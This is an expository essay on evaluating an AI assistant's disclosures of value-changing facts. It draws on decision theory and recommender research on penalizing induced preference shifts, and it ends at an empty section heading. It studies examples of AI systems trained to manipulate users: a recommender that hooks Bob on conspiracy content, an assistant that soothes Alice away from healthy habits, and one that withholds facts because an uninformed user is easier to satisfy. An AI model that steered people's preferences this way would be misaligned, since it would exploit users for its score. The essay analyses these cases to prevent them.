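# Judging an AI assistant's disclosures by how a person's preferences would have changed without it

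## Why facts that change a person's values are hard to evaluate

AI systems can cause preference change, a change in what a person wants, sometimes just by telling the truth. An assistant that helps people order food, pick a degree or plan a holiday has access to many facts that would improve their choices, and to a few that would make them stop wanting the thing they had asked for help in getting. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a precise account of what information is worth, but that account assumes the person's wants are fixed. When a fact changes those wants, learning it can be good judged by what the person wanted before and bad judged by what they want afterwards, or the reverse.

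A *disclosure* is when an assistant tells a person a true fact, whether or not the person asked for it. A *value-changing fact* changes what a person wants, or how much they want it, and not just their beliefs about how to get it.

### Wants, beliefs and utilities

A preference is a comparison between two alternatives. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli say that someone prefers hiking to a film if they want to hike more than they want to watch the film, and is indifferent if they want both equally. They take preferences to be states of mind that cause choices, while many economists use the word as shorthand for the choices themselves. The difference matters when software infers what people want from what they click.

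A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers more. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In standard decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility.

Most everyday changes of preference start with a change in belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences describes someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may switch brands, though she wants healthy teeth as much as ever. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of such cases, a person has one unchanging evaluation of every complete way the world might be. Learning a fact rules out the worlds in which it is false, leaving the person with exactly the preferences they already held on the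 supposition that the fact was true.

A rough test is therefore to ask someone what they would want if the fact were true, then tell them it is true and see what they want. If the answers agree, they learned a better way to get something they already wanted. If the answers differ, either they considered the hypothetical carelessly or their values changed.

Not everyone accepts that a person's values ever change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, together with new information about prices and income, could explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that this approach can cover every case. Childhood favourites lose their charm, hormones and blood sugar change what people seek, and self-restraint is hard to explain unless motives can change. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an intermediate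 case, in which people specify more precisely a commitment they already endorse, and distinguishes this from a transformation of preferences. Someone who has always cared about animals in principle and now works out what that means for their diet might be an example, though real cases will often be hard to classify.

### What free information is worth when wants stay fixed

Maya is about to sign a one-year contract for a weekly food box and must choose meat or vegetables. The meat box has a utility of 10 by her present values, and the vegetable box has a utility of 6. Suppose first that she lacks an ordinary fact, whether the refrigeration in the meat supplier's van works. She thinks there is an even chance that it is broken, and spoiled meat is worth 0 to her. The meat box then has an expected utility of 5, so she would sign for vegetables and get 6. Now suppose she could find out about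 the van with a free phone call. Half the time she would learn that it is fine and take the meat for 10, and otherwise she would take the vegetables for 6. Her expected utility with the call is 8, compared with 6 without it, so the call is worth 2.

The *value of information* is that difference: the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before, measured by a given utility function. Suppose that learning will reveal exactly one of several possible answers, $E_1, E_2$ and so on, and write $EU(a \mid E_k)$ for the expected utility of option $a$ given answer $E_k$. Then

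$$V = \sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E_k) \;-\; \max_a EU(a).$$

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that $V$ is never negative when the information is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

To prove the theorem, let $g(a,k)$ be $P(E_k)$ times $EU(a \mid E_k)$, the amount that option $a$ contributes through answer $k$. Someone who chooses now must pick one option for all the answers, so the best they can do is $\max_a \sum_k g(a,k)$. Someone who chooses later can pick the best option for each answer, which gives $\sum_k \max_a g(a,k)$. They could still pick the same option every time, so they can't do worse by waiting, and they do strictly better unless some one option is best whatever the answer. Skyrms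 points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the whole theorem rests on the order in which one adds and maximizes. In the van example, meat contributes 5 through a working refrigerator and 0 through a broken one, while vegetables contribute 3 through each, so the best single option totals 6 and choosing separately for each answer totals 8.

Learning something true can still leave a person worse off through bad luck. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. They then learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out, but the day is windy and they get 6 instead of 8. Learning whether it was raining was still a good bet. Beforehand, they had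 a two-in-three chance of an expected 10 and a one-in-three chance of 8, which averages about 9.3, more than the 8 they would get by staying in.

Good's theorem does not apply to someone deciding what another person should learn, and the same example helps to explain why. Good published this limit in 1974, and Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* mentions it in passing. A friend who has seen the wind can predict that the words "it isn't raining" will leave the listener worse off by 2, and would do better to mention the wind. An assistant deciding what to disclose is in the friend's position, so Good's theorem would not settle its choice even if nobody's values ever changed.

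Skyrms lists other assumptions that the proof needs. Finding out must not alter the facts that matter to the decision, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello lights a precious match to check that it is dry. The learner must also be certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. Neth shows that without certainty about revising correctly, a rational person may have to refuse free information.

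Using the same utilities on both sides of the minus sign also assumes that learning doesn't change them, which is easy to miss in the notation. Neth states this assumption outright and sets aside any learning that changes the learner's utility function.

### One disclosure, two verdicts

In another version of the example, the fact is about the farm instead of the van. Maya's assistant has information on how the supplier keeps its animals, and can predict that learning it would lead her to rate the meat box at 2 and the vegetable box at 7. This would be a change in her values because, if asked yesterday, she would have sincerely said she would still want meat from a farm run that way.

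| | Maya's present values | Her values after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Meat box | 10 | 2 |
| Vegetable box | 6 | 7 |

Maya signs for meat if the assistant keeps quiet and for vegetables if it tells her. The disclosure is a loss of 4 by her old values (from 10 to 6) and a gain of 5 by her new values (from 2 to 7).

Good's proof assumes that, after each answer, the learner picks the option that maximizes the same utility function used to score the result. That assumption fails for Maya because the disclosure changes her utility function. Judged by her old values, her new choice may not be the best option, and may even be worse than the one she would have picked without the disclosure.

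The same clash arises whenever a fact changes only a person's values and flips a strict preference between two options. Before the disclosure, Maya already picks the best box by her old values, so the fact can't improve her choice by those values. Afterwards she picks the best box by her new values, so the fact can't have made her choice worse by the new ones. Such a fact will therefore look like a loss by the old values and a gain by the new ones, whether it is about animal welfare or comes from a cult recruiter. Using only the old values, or only the new ones, gives the same answer in both cases.

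The gain of 5 and the loss of 4 cannot be combined as they stand into a net value of 1 for the disclosure, because utility functions have no natural unit. Savage's theorem, as Torsell sets it out, does not fix the zero point or scale of a person's utilities. If all of Maya's new values were multiplied by ten, she would make exactly the same choices, but the gain would be 50.

Philosophers have studied this problem in larger decisions. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), a blog post, describes someone whose ranking of the options will reverse in two hours, and raises the question of which utility function should guide the choice now. Pettigrew took up this question in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child. He argues that people in this situation should treat themselves as a collective of selves with different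 values.

Suppose that Maya's two sets of values do share a scale. With equal weights, the meat box gets a collective score of 12 and the vegetable box gets 13, so the vegetables win. If her present self gets more than five ninths of the weight, the meat wins. Someone must therefore choose the scale and the weights before the method can give an answer. The Maya who rates meat at 2 also exists only if the assistant speaks, so it is unclear whether her ratings should count in deciding whether it speaks.

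People sometimes deal with conflicts between their present and future selves by avoiding information. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model an agent whose preferences are inconsistent over time and who consumes something that may harm their later welfare. The agent can learn for free how harmful it is, but may stop learning early because they cannot commit to future behaviour. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, an experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of subjects ignored free information about calories, and the at-risk subjects among them ate significantly more as a result. In both cases the information concerns only consequences, so neither involves a fact that changes the person's values. But both cast doubt on the idea that more information is always welcome, since ignorance can help a person keep to a plan or give them an excuse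 to break one.

### The same problem at the scale of a platform

A *recommender system* is software that picks which videos, songs, posts or products to show each user from a large catalogue. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, in this case what it shows to whom. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain that such systems estimate what people like mostly from past behaviour, often assuming that users who behave alike have similar preferences. Commercial systems are designed to increase clicks, purchases and time on the platform. But behaviour also shapes preferences, so a system that steers what people do changes the preferences it will later infer from their behaviour. Maya's assistant faces one decision about one fact, whereas a large platform makes selections for millions of people all day,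 and most of those selections don't look like attempts to influence anybody.

Training can reward the system for causing such changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that a system trained to maximize engagement over time scores each interaction by the user's preferences at that moment, so it can score higher by making users more responsive. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them after exposure. The first exposure scores −100 because he still dislikes it, but each later one scores 100 because his preferences have changed. Over any run of more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories and keep showing them.

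They describe an assistant with the same fault. Alice asks for help eating healthily. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries works better than continually encouraging good habits. She ends up truly satisfied with the diet she had wanted to give up.

Maya's assistant would do no better under this kind of training. If it were scored on her satisfaction with the box she gets, it would score 10 by keeping quiet and 7 by speaking, so it would stay silent because an uninformed Maya is easier to please. The two scores come from different utility functions, and theory gives no justification for comparing them, but training would still reward the higher one. Scoring everything by the values she starts with also favours silence, by 10 to 6, and Carroll and colleagues warn that this rule can lock people into whatever they wanted when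 the system first learned their preferences.

One proposed solution, developed mainly for recommender systems, compares how a person's preferences change under an AI system's influence with how they would have changed without it, and penalizes the difference. Can an assistant like Maya's use that baseline, the course of events without the system, to decide which value-changing facts to disclose?

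## What "natural" preference change means

To compare what Maya wants with what she would have wanted without her assistant, we have to specify what "without" means. The assistant might be missing from her life, present but silent, or replaced by a search engine, and she might end up with different preferences in each case. The computer scientist Micah Carroll led two papers, from 2022 and 2024, that define natural preference change differently, and the 2024 definition is more exact.

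### A model in which the person can change

The usual mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, and a transition function $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores each step. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps. The same reward function scores every step, so the model cannot represent a person whose wants change along the way.

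In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make room with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\} \rangle.$$

The new element is $\Theta$, a set of cognitive states. Each $\theta$ includes everything in a person's head that affects how they would rate a step, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function becomes $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so a single action can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. Maya rates the meat box at 10 and the vegetable box at 6 in one cognitive state, and at 2 and 7 in another. Telling her about the farm moves her between these states without changing the boxes.

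Carroll and colleagues argue that treating Maya's mind as part of the world, and writing a single reward function that depends on it, only hides the problem. Someone must still decide whether to judge a change in Maya's preferences by the ones she had before it or the ones she has after.

Carroll and colleagues also define a person's reward function in practical terms, as whatever the best available preference-learning method would infer about how the person now rates each step. Such methods have trouble separating wants from beliefs and moods. Suppose Maya assumes that the refrigeration in the supplier's van works, and the assistant tells her that it is broken. If the method asks her to rate "the meat box", her rating drops from 10 to 0, and her reward function appears to have changed. If it asks her about fresh meat and spoiled meat separately, her ratings stay the same. Carroll and colleagues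 think it would be strange to count a change of belief as a change of reward function, but in their model the boundary depends on what the learning method can distinguish. So unless designers separate beliefs from wants beforehand, an ordinary fact about a van and a value-changing fact about a farm can look alike in a DR-MDP.

### Bob with and without the system

Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to want them after exposure, is about the smallest DR-MDP that shows the problem. At each step the system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it puts him in the influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his natural one. By his natural reward function, a step of conspiracy content scores −100 and a step of nothing scores 10. By his influenced reward function, the content scores 100 and nothing scores −100. Over three steps the totals are:

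| Policy | Natural Bob scores every step | Influenced Bob scores every step | Bob scores each step as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show it | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show it | −300 | 300 | 100 |

A recommender trained on long-run engagement is scored as in the last column, so showing the content raises its total score over three or more steps. The two middle columns conflict completely, and no policy is best by both. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is optimal by every reward function the person could reach.

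To say what the system did to Bob, they need something to compare him with. They assume an *inaction policy*, written $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step and stands for the system's absence. Let $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ be a path of cognitive states. The *natural reward evolution* is then the probability distribution over such paths under the inaction policy:

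$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This is a formal version of *natural preference evolution*, the way a person's preferences would change over time without the AI system's influence. A policy $\pi$ *influences* the person's reward function if it produces any other distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Left alone, Bob stays in his natural state at every step with probability 1. If the system always shows him conspiracy content, he starts in the natural state but is in the influenced state at every later step. The two distributions over his states differ, so the system has influenced him.

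A defender of engagement scoring might object that the rewards are rigged, because if natural Bob really hated the prospect of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and the increases would never end. They defend the original values as ones Bob might plausibly report if asked in each state. The dispute affects whether influencing Bob yields a higher total reward, but not whether the system influenced him, because the definition of influence contains no rewards. It compares only which cognitive states occur, when, and with what probability. This is useful in Maya's case, because we can ask whether the assistant changed her path even without a common scale for her old and new utilities.

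Maya's path is less certain than Bob's. Suppose that without the assistant she has a one-in-five chance of watching a documentary about the farm in March, which would change her values in the same way. Her natural evolution is then a mixture of two paths, with a four-in-five chance that she keeps her present values and a one-in-five chance that she changes in March. An assistant that tells her in January influences her by making the change certain. It would influence her even if she were sure to see the documentary, because she would change two months earlier and the definition compares whole paths. An assistant that steered her away from the documentary would also influence her, by keeping her values as they are.

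The definition also doesn't depend on how the change comes about. Suppose the assistant blocks the documentary and, in March, tells Maya about the farm with a probability of one in five. It now controls whether she changes, but the distribution of her paths is the same as before, so by the definition it has not influenced her.

Influence does not have to be deliberate either. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also define an objective as creating *incentives for reward influence* if every optimal policy influences the person. Their example is a system that scores well only by acting as randomly as possible. If random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, that objective creates an incentive for influence, even though the score does not depend on anyone's preferences. Some earlier work uses "incentive" only when changing the person helps the system to score, and treats other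 influence as accidental.

Influence can also be welcome. Diana, another of their characters, is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case has exactly the same states, actions, rewards and transitions as Bob's, so the trainer influences Diana in the same sense that the recommender influences Bob. Many people will feel differently about the two cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a DR-MDP may not contain enough information to identify the right behaviour, even where there is one.

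The definition is all or nothing, too. A policy that shifts one probability by a thousandth influences the person, as does one that converts them overnight, and almost any real system will do at least the former. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a graded version. They compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$ by measuring the distance $d$ between the average preferences that each produces at time $t$:

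$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

An acceptable policy must keep this distance under a limit at every step and keep the sum of the distances under a total limit, so small or slow changes can pass. Because the distance is based on averages, it can miss influence. Suppose Maya would have rated meat at 10 without the assistant, and with it is equally likely to end up at 5 or 15. The average is still 10, so the measured distance is zero, even though the assistant has influenced her by the 2024 definition.

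### The omniscient user and the random feed

The earlier definition, from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), starts instead from *safe shifts*, preference changes that designers decide to trust and use as a baseline for measuring other changes. The simplest baseline would be the user's initial preferences, with no change at all, but people's preferences change all the time without manipulation. The paper therefore defines natural shifts by an ideal, as those a user would undergo if they were "omniscient" and had full control over how their preferences evolved. Such a user could reach all the content directly and process it, instead of choosing from the short and biased list that a recommender offers.

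Nobody can collect data from people like that, so Carroll and colleagues use a *random recommender*, which shows items picked at random, as an approximation. A random list is still short, but no policy has chosen its items to get a result. The paper's working definition of natural preferences is therefore those a user would have after interacting with the random recommender, and its experiments penalize departures from them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, also from 2022, similarly uses a natural distribution for *delicate state*, meaning a part of the world, such as a person's preferences, that is hard to write a goal for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

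Elsewhere in the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender at all. This ideal differs from the omniscient user, who has seen everything in the catalogue, because a person with no recommender may see very little of it. The difference is easy to overlook with a video feed, since both ideals remove the algorithm that chooses the videos, and missing any particular video rarely matters much. When judging an assistant's disclosures, however, the answer depends on which ideal is used.

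An omniscient Maya already knows how the farm keeps its animals and, if this knowledge affects her as the assistant predicts, prefers the vegetable box. A Maya with no assistant may never hear about the farm, in which case she goes on preferring meat. The *induced shift* is the part of a preference change that is due to the AI system, measured against a baseline. If the baseline for "natural" change is the unassisted Maya, telling the real Maya about the farm causes an induced shift and keeping quiet causes none. If the baseline is the omniscient Maya, telling the real Maya closes the gap between her preference and the baseline, and keeping quiet leaves it open.

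The second half of the ideal is full control over one's own preferences. With that control, Maya could learn about the farm and decide to go on enjoying meat. Whether she would depends on her *meta-preferences*, her preferences about her own preferences and how they change. Knowing every fact about farming would not determine them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticizes the random-recommender definition because some users like how content changes them, and only their meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. The paper calls the reasoning behind penalizing unnatural shifts promising but the execution lacking.

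Using a random feed is also different from closing the app. In the model of users behind the 2022 simulations, people adapt their preferences partly to what they expect to see in future, so a random feed shapes their preferences too. It may still be a useful reference point because nobody designed it to produce a particular outcome.

### What could stand in for an assistant's absence

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition requires someone to specify what doing nothing amounts to, which they concede is difficult in practice. They defend the inaction policy mainly as a tool for theoretical analysis, and they advise more caution about possible influence where inaction is especially hard to specify. In one of their examples, a recommender must serve either ordinary news or clickbait. They treat the news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default, but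 they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Researchers who study whether social media algorithms "amplify" certain content have run into the same difficulty. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes amplification as extra reach compared with some "neutral baseline". In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue that no baseline is universally correct or neutral. A researcher could compare a feed with posts in reverse chronological order, randomly selected items or last year's version of the algorithm. Stray and his coauthors recommend stating the choice openly and, better still, comparing several algorithms.

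An assistant has even less of a neutral default than a feed does. If Maya asks how the farm keeps its animals and the assistant says nothing or changes the subject, she might reasonably infer that the answer is bad. There are at least seven baselines for judging what the assistant does with the fact, and they differ in what they count as influence.

| Baseline | If the assistant tells Maya about the farm | If it keeps quiet |
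|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | The whole change counts | Nothing counts, unless she changes for another reason |
| No assistant at all | Counts to the extent that she was unlikely to find out alone | Counts if the assistant made her less likely to find out |
| The same assistant, silent on this one fact | The whole change counts | Never counts |
| A search engine | Counts if she would not have searched for it and found it | Counts if she would have |
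| Another assistant | Counts if the other one would have kept quiet | Counts if the other one would have told her |
| Randomly chosen true facts | Counts, less her chance of hearing it at random | Counts by that same chance, which is usually small |
| Full information | Doesn't count, if this was the only fact that would change her | Counts |

Present preferences are the easiest baseline to apply, because using them doesn't require estimating what would have happened otherwise. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues call them a very crude choice, because every change is then treated as suspect, including changes the system had no part in. If Maya saw the documentary on her own, her new values would still count as a deviation. They also warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a harm of this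 kind in simulations, where anchoring an assistant more strongly to people's past preferences consistently lowered the population's utility. Updating the assistant's model of its users faster might offset some of the harm.

The baseline closest to the ordinary meaning of "without it" is one with no assistant at all. Suppose that Maya, working alone, would spend an evening comparing suppliers and have a 30% chance of coming across the facts about the farm. If the assistant does the comparing for her and keeps quiet about those facts, that chance falls to 5%. Compared with having no assistant, telling her raises the chance that her values change by 70 percentage points and keeping quiet lowers it by 25, so both influence her. An assistant that takes over someone's research changes what they are likely to learn, even if it never mentions anything controversial.

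This baseline also needs a starting date. The natural reward evolution in a DR-MDP begins from the person's cognitive state at the start of the modelled period. If the assistant has spent the past year making meat sound delicious, a baseline that switches it off today still includes that year's influence. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* describes an alternative from earlier work, in which the recommender serves content according to the preferences the user would have had if they had never interacted with it. This would exclude the past year's influence, but it requires imagining a Maya who is further from the real one.

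The comparison also needs an end date. Stray and colleagues argue that any measure of amplification should state its time horizon, since users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. An unassisted Maya would probably hear nothing about the farm in the week before she signs, but she might well hear about it over the year of the contract. The same disclosure could therefore have a large influence on her preferences next week and a small one next winter. The comparison must also specify who else loses their assistant. If only Maya does, a friend whose assistant mentioned the farm might pass the news on. Stray and colleagues describe a similar problem in platform experiments, where people using a new algorithm still interact with the control group and so contaminate the comparison.

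If we only want to know what one sentence does to Maya, the cleanest baseline is the same assistant keeping quiet about that one fact, with everything else unchanged, including all the research it has done for her. But using this baseline means assuming that silence is never influence, so the comparison would miss the 25-point drop in Maya's chance of finding out for herself. That drop has already happened in the baseline.

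With a search engine as the baseline, the effect of a disclosure depends on whether Maya would have asked. If she would have typed in the farm's name and read the first result, answering her question changes little, but volunteering the fact while she is choosing a delivery slot could change a lot. Many people would recognize this distinction between answering and volunteering. However, a search engine also ranks its results, so using it as the baseline counts one company's ranking algorithm as natural.

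Comparing the assistant with a rival has a similar drawback. If every assistant on the market volunteers facts about farms, none of them influences anyone by this standard, and the same is true if they all keep quiet. Such comparisons can still answer a narrower question. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measures shifts in people's reported values after a conversation with a language model against a control group that received AI material without the interaction, so it isolates what the conversation added to exposure alone. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of reference policy open and suggest that it should suit the setting. Minimal intervention may be right in some contexts, while in education the comparison might be with a human tutor. Tutors change what pupils care about, so an AI tutor that did this to the same degree would not have exceeded its role by that standard. For Maya, the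 comparison might be with a well-informed friend who cooks.

Randomly chosen true facts are the closest equivalent of the random recommender. A video platform can draw at random from the videos it holds, but an assistant's designers would first have to decide which facts to draw from. If they list twenty facts about the two boxes and the assistant mentions five at random, Maya has a one-in-four chance of hearing about the farm. If they draw from everything in an encyclopedia, her chance is practically zero. What Maya hears depends mostly on the designers' list, and by choosing it they have already made a judgement about relevance.

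Full information applies the omniscient ideal of 2022 to disclosures. Carroll and colleagues connect it with ideal observer theory, an older idea in philosophy that evaluates things from the standpoint of someone fully informed, impartial and calm. The philosopher Roderick Firth required this observer to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues' own definitions cover only cognitive states that some policy could bring about. No assistant can make Maya omniscient, so full information falls outside the natural evolution of a DR-MDP.

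It is also a poor guide to single disclosures, because an assistant can share only a few facts at a time. Suppose Maya would rate the meat box at 2 and the vegetable box at 1 if she knew everything, including how the vegetable grower treats its pickers. She would then order meat, as she would today. But if the assistant tells her only about the farm, she orders vegetables, which she would not choose with either her current information or full information.

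## How recommender research measures and penalizes induced shifts

A platform can use a definition of natural preference change only if it can estimate that change. It has records of what people clicked on under the algorithm it ran, but not of what they wanted or what they would have come to want under a different algorithm. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate both before deploying a new recommender, and to use the estimates in training it. In their conference talk slides, they divide the work into monitoring preference shifts, quantifying the unwanted ones and optimizing against them.

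### From clicks to preferences

Carroll and colleagues represent each item in a catalogue as a vector $x$, a list of $d$ numbers that might record how sensational a news story is or how long it runs. A person's preferences at time $t$ are another vector of the same length, $u_t$. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives the item's engagement value:

$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t.$$

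At each step, the recommender shows a list of items, called a *slate*, and the person picks one. An item's value is high when it has plenty of what the person currently wants. Their preferences are part of a hidden state, which includes anything else that affects their later behaviour. The next hidden state depends on the present one and on the slate, so the slate can change what the person wants.

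To work back from clicks to preferences, a researcher needs a *choice model*, a rule for how people turn preferences into clicks. Carroll and colleagues' method takes this rule as given. In their experiments it is

$$\mathbb{P}(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto \mathbb{P}(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u_t},$$

where $\mathbb{P}(s_t = x)$ is the item's share of the slate $s_t$ and $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks what they like. Suppose half of a slate is worth 1 to someone and the other half is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$ they pick from the better half 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ they do so 98% of the time.

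Without a choice model, the same clicks would fit several explanations. Someone who starts clicking on conspiracy videos may have come to like them, or may like them no more than before and have become careless about clicking. Some algorithms estimate the choice rule and the preference changes together, but Carroll and colleagues rejected them because they require preferences to change linearly and the designer to know the size of the hidden state. Earlier studies of preference shifts made the even stronger assumption that the researcher knows the whole rule by which preferences change.

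The next step is to train a neural network on past slates and choices. From a person's history $h_t$, meaning the slates and choices up to time $t$, the network produces a probability distribution over their next preferences, $u_{t+1}$. Nobody can check this output directly, because no log contains preferences, so the choice model converts it into a prediction about the next click:

$$\mathbb{P}(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{u} \mathbb{P}(u_{t+1} = u \mid h_t)\, \mathbb{P}(x_{t+1} \mid u, s_{t+1}).$$

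Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the clicks people actually made. If people's tastes change, the network can predict well only by learning how they change, though nobody specifies a rule for this. Good predictions don't guarantee that the network has inferred the right preferences, since different distributions over preferences can imply exactly the same clicks. Carroll and colleagues found that restricting the shape of the distributions was enough to avoid this problem in their experiments.

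### Simulating a recommender that nobody has deployed

The trained network can then simulate a person's clicks. The researcher gives it a real history, samples a slate from the new policy, samples a click from the network's prediction, and adds both to the history. Repeating these steps produces one possible future, and averaging over many futures gives an estimate of what the person would want under the new policy. Doing the same with a random recommender gives an estimate of their natural preferences.

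A simulation that starts today includes any effects the current recommender has already had on people, and so does a baseline that switches Maya's assistant off today. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One uses a person's later behavior to estimate what they wanted at the start. The other uses that estimate to simulate how the same person would have changed if a different policy had been running from their first day. No one lives through both histories, so there are no true examples to train the second network on. The researchers instead train it to reconstruct the histories that did occur and hope that it generalizes.

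The penalty depends on these two networks. At every training step, the recommender's score includes an estimate of what this simulated user would want by that point if their feed had been random.

### What the distance formula measures

Suppose we have a person's preferences under a policy $\pi$, and also their preferences on a path of safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues define the distance between the two paths as

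$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Both terms score the item the person picked under $\pi$. The first uses the preferences they had when they picked it, and the second uses the preferences they would have had on the safe path. The distance is large when the person enjoys items they would not have enjoyed with their safe-path preferences.

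In the experiments, preferences and items are two-dimensional vectors of length 1, so each is a direction on a circle. An item's engagement value is the cosine of the angle between it and the person's preferences. Suppose a recommender moves someone's preferences from 130° to 270°, and they then pick an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 under their current preferences and −0.77 under their initial ones, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance measured from their initial preferences.

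If the recommender moves the same person just as far but they then pick an item at 200°, halfway between their old and new preferences, both terms are 0.34 and $D$ is zero. If they pick an item at 130°, $D$ is −1.77. So $D$ is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It measures how much the value of someone's choices depends on the move, not how far their preferences have moved. This has some merit, because a platform gains little from changing people unless it can then serve them something they would not have liked before. But all three cases would count as influence under Carroll's 2024 definition, and the formula detects only the first. Carroll and colleagues say other measures could easily replace it.

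The formula also subtracts one utility function from another, though the two may have no common scale. Suppose Maya would never have heard about the farm without her assistant. If it tells her, she picks the vegetable box, which is worth 7 by her new values and 6 by the values she would have kept, so the distance is 1. Multiplying her new values by ten would make the distance 64. The experiments avoid this problem by making every preference vector the same length, so simulated users can come to want different things but can't come to care more or less about everything.

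### The penalized objective

Carroll and colleagues penalize distance from two safe paths. On one, the person keeps their initial preferences $u_0$ throughout. On the other, they have the natural preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that a random recommender would produce, which stand in for those of an omniscient user. With weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ on the two penalties, the full objective is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{rnd}}_{0:T}).$$

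Expanding the distances leaves a weight of $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$ on engagement by current preferences, $\nu_1$ on engagement by initial preferences and $\nu_2$ on engagement by natural preferences. If the first weight is positive, we can divide by it to get the objective that they use in training:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top \left(u_t^{\pi} + w_1 u_0 + w_2 u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right)\right].$$

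Here $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the person picked under $\pi$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights on their initial and natural preferences after the division.

After this rearrangement, the penalty amounts to scoring every item by a weighted average of three sets of preferences: the person's actual ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed with a random feed. The experiments weight all three equally by setting $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ added up to 1, the person's actual preferences would have no weight in the objective. Pettigrew's method for changing selves also takes a weighted sum, but the sum here includes the preferences of a hypothetical self.

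Carroll and colleagues describe the sum as a way to hedge against uncertainty about how much a preference change is worth. They point out that training a recommender only on engagement already sets that value at zero, because the recommender would score just as well after completely overwriting someone's preferences, as long as the person stayed engaged.

### The simulated platform

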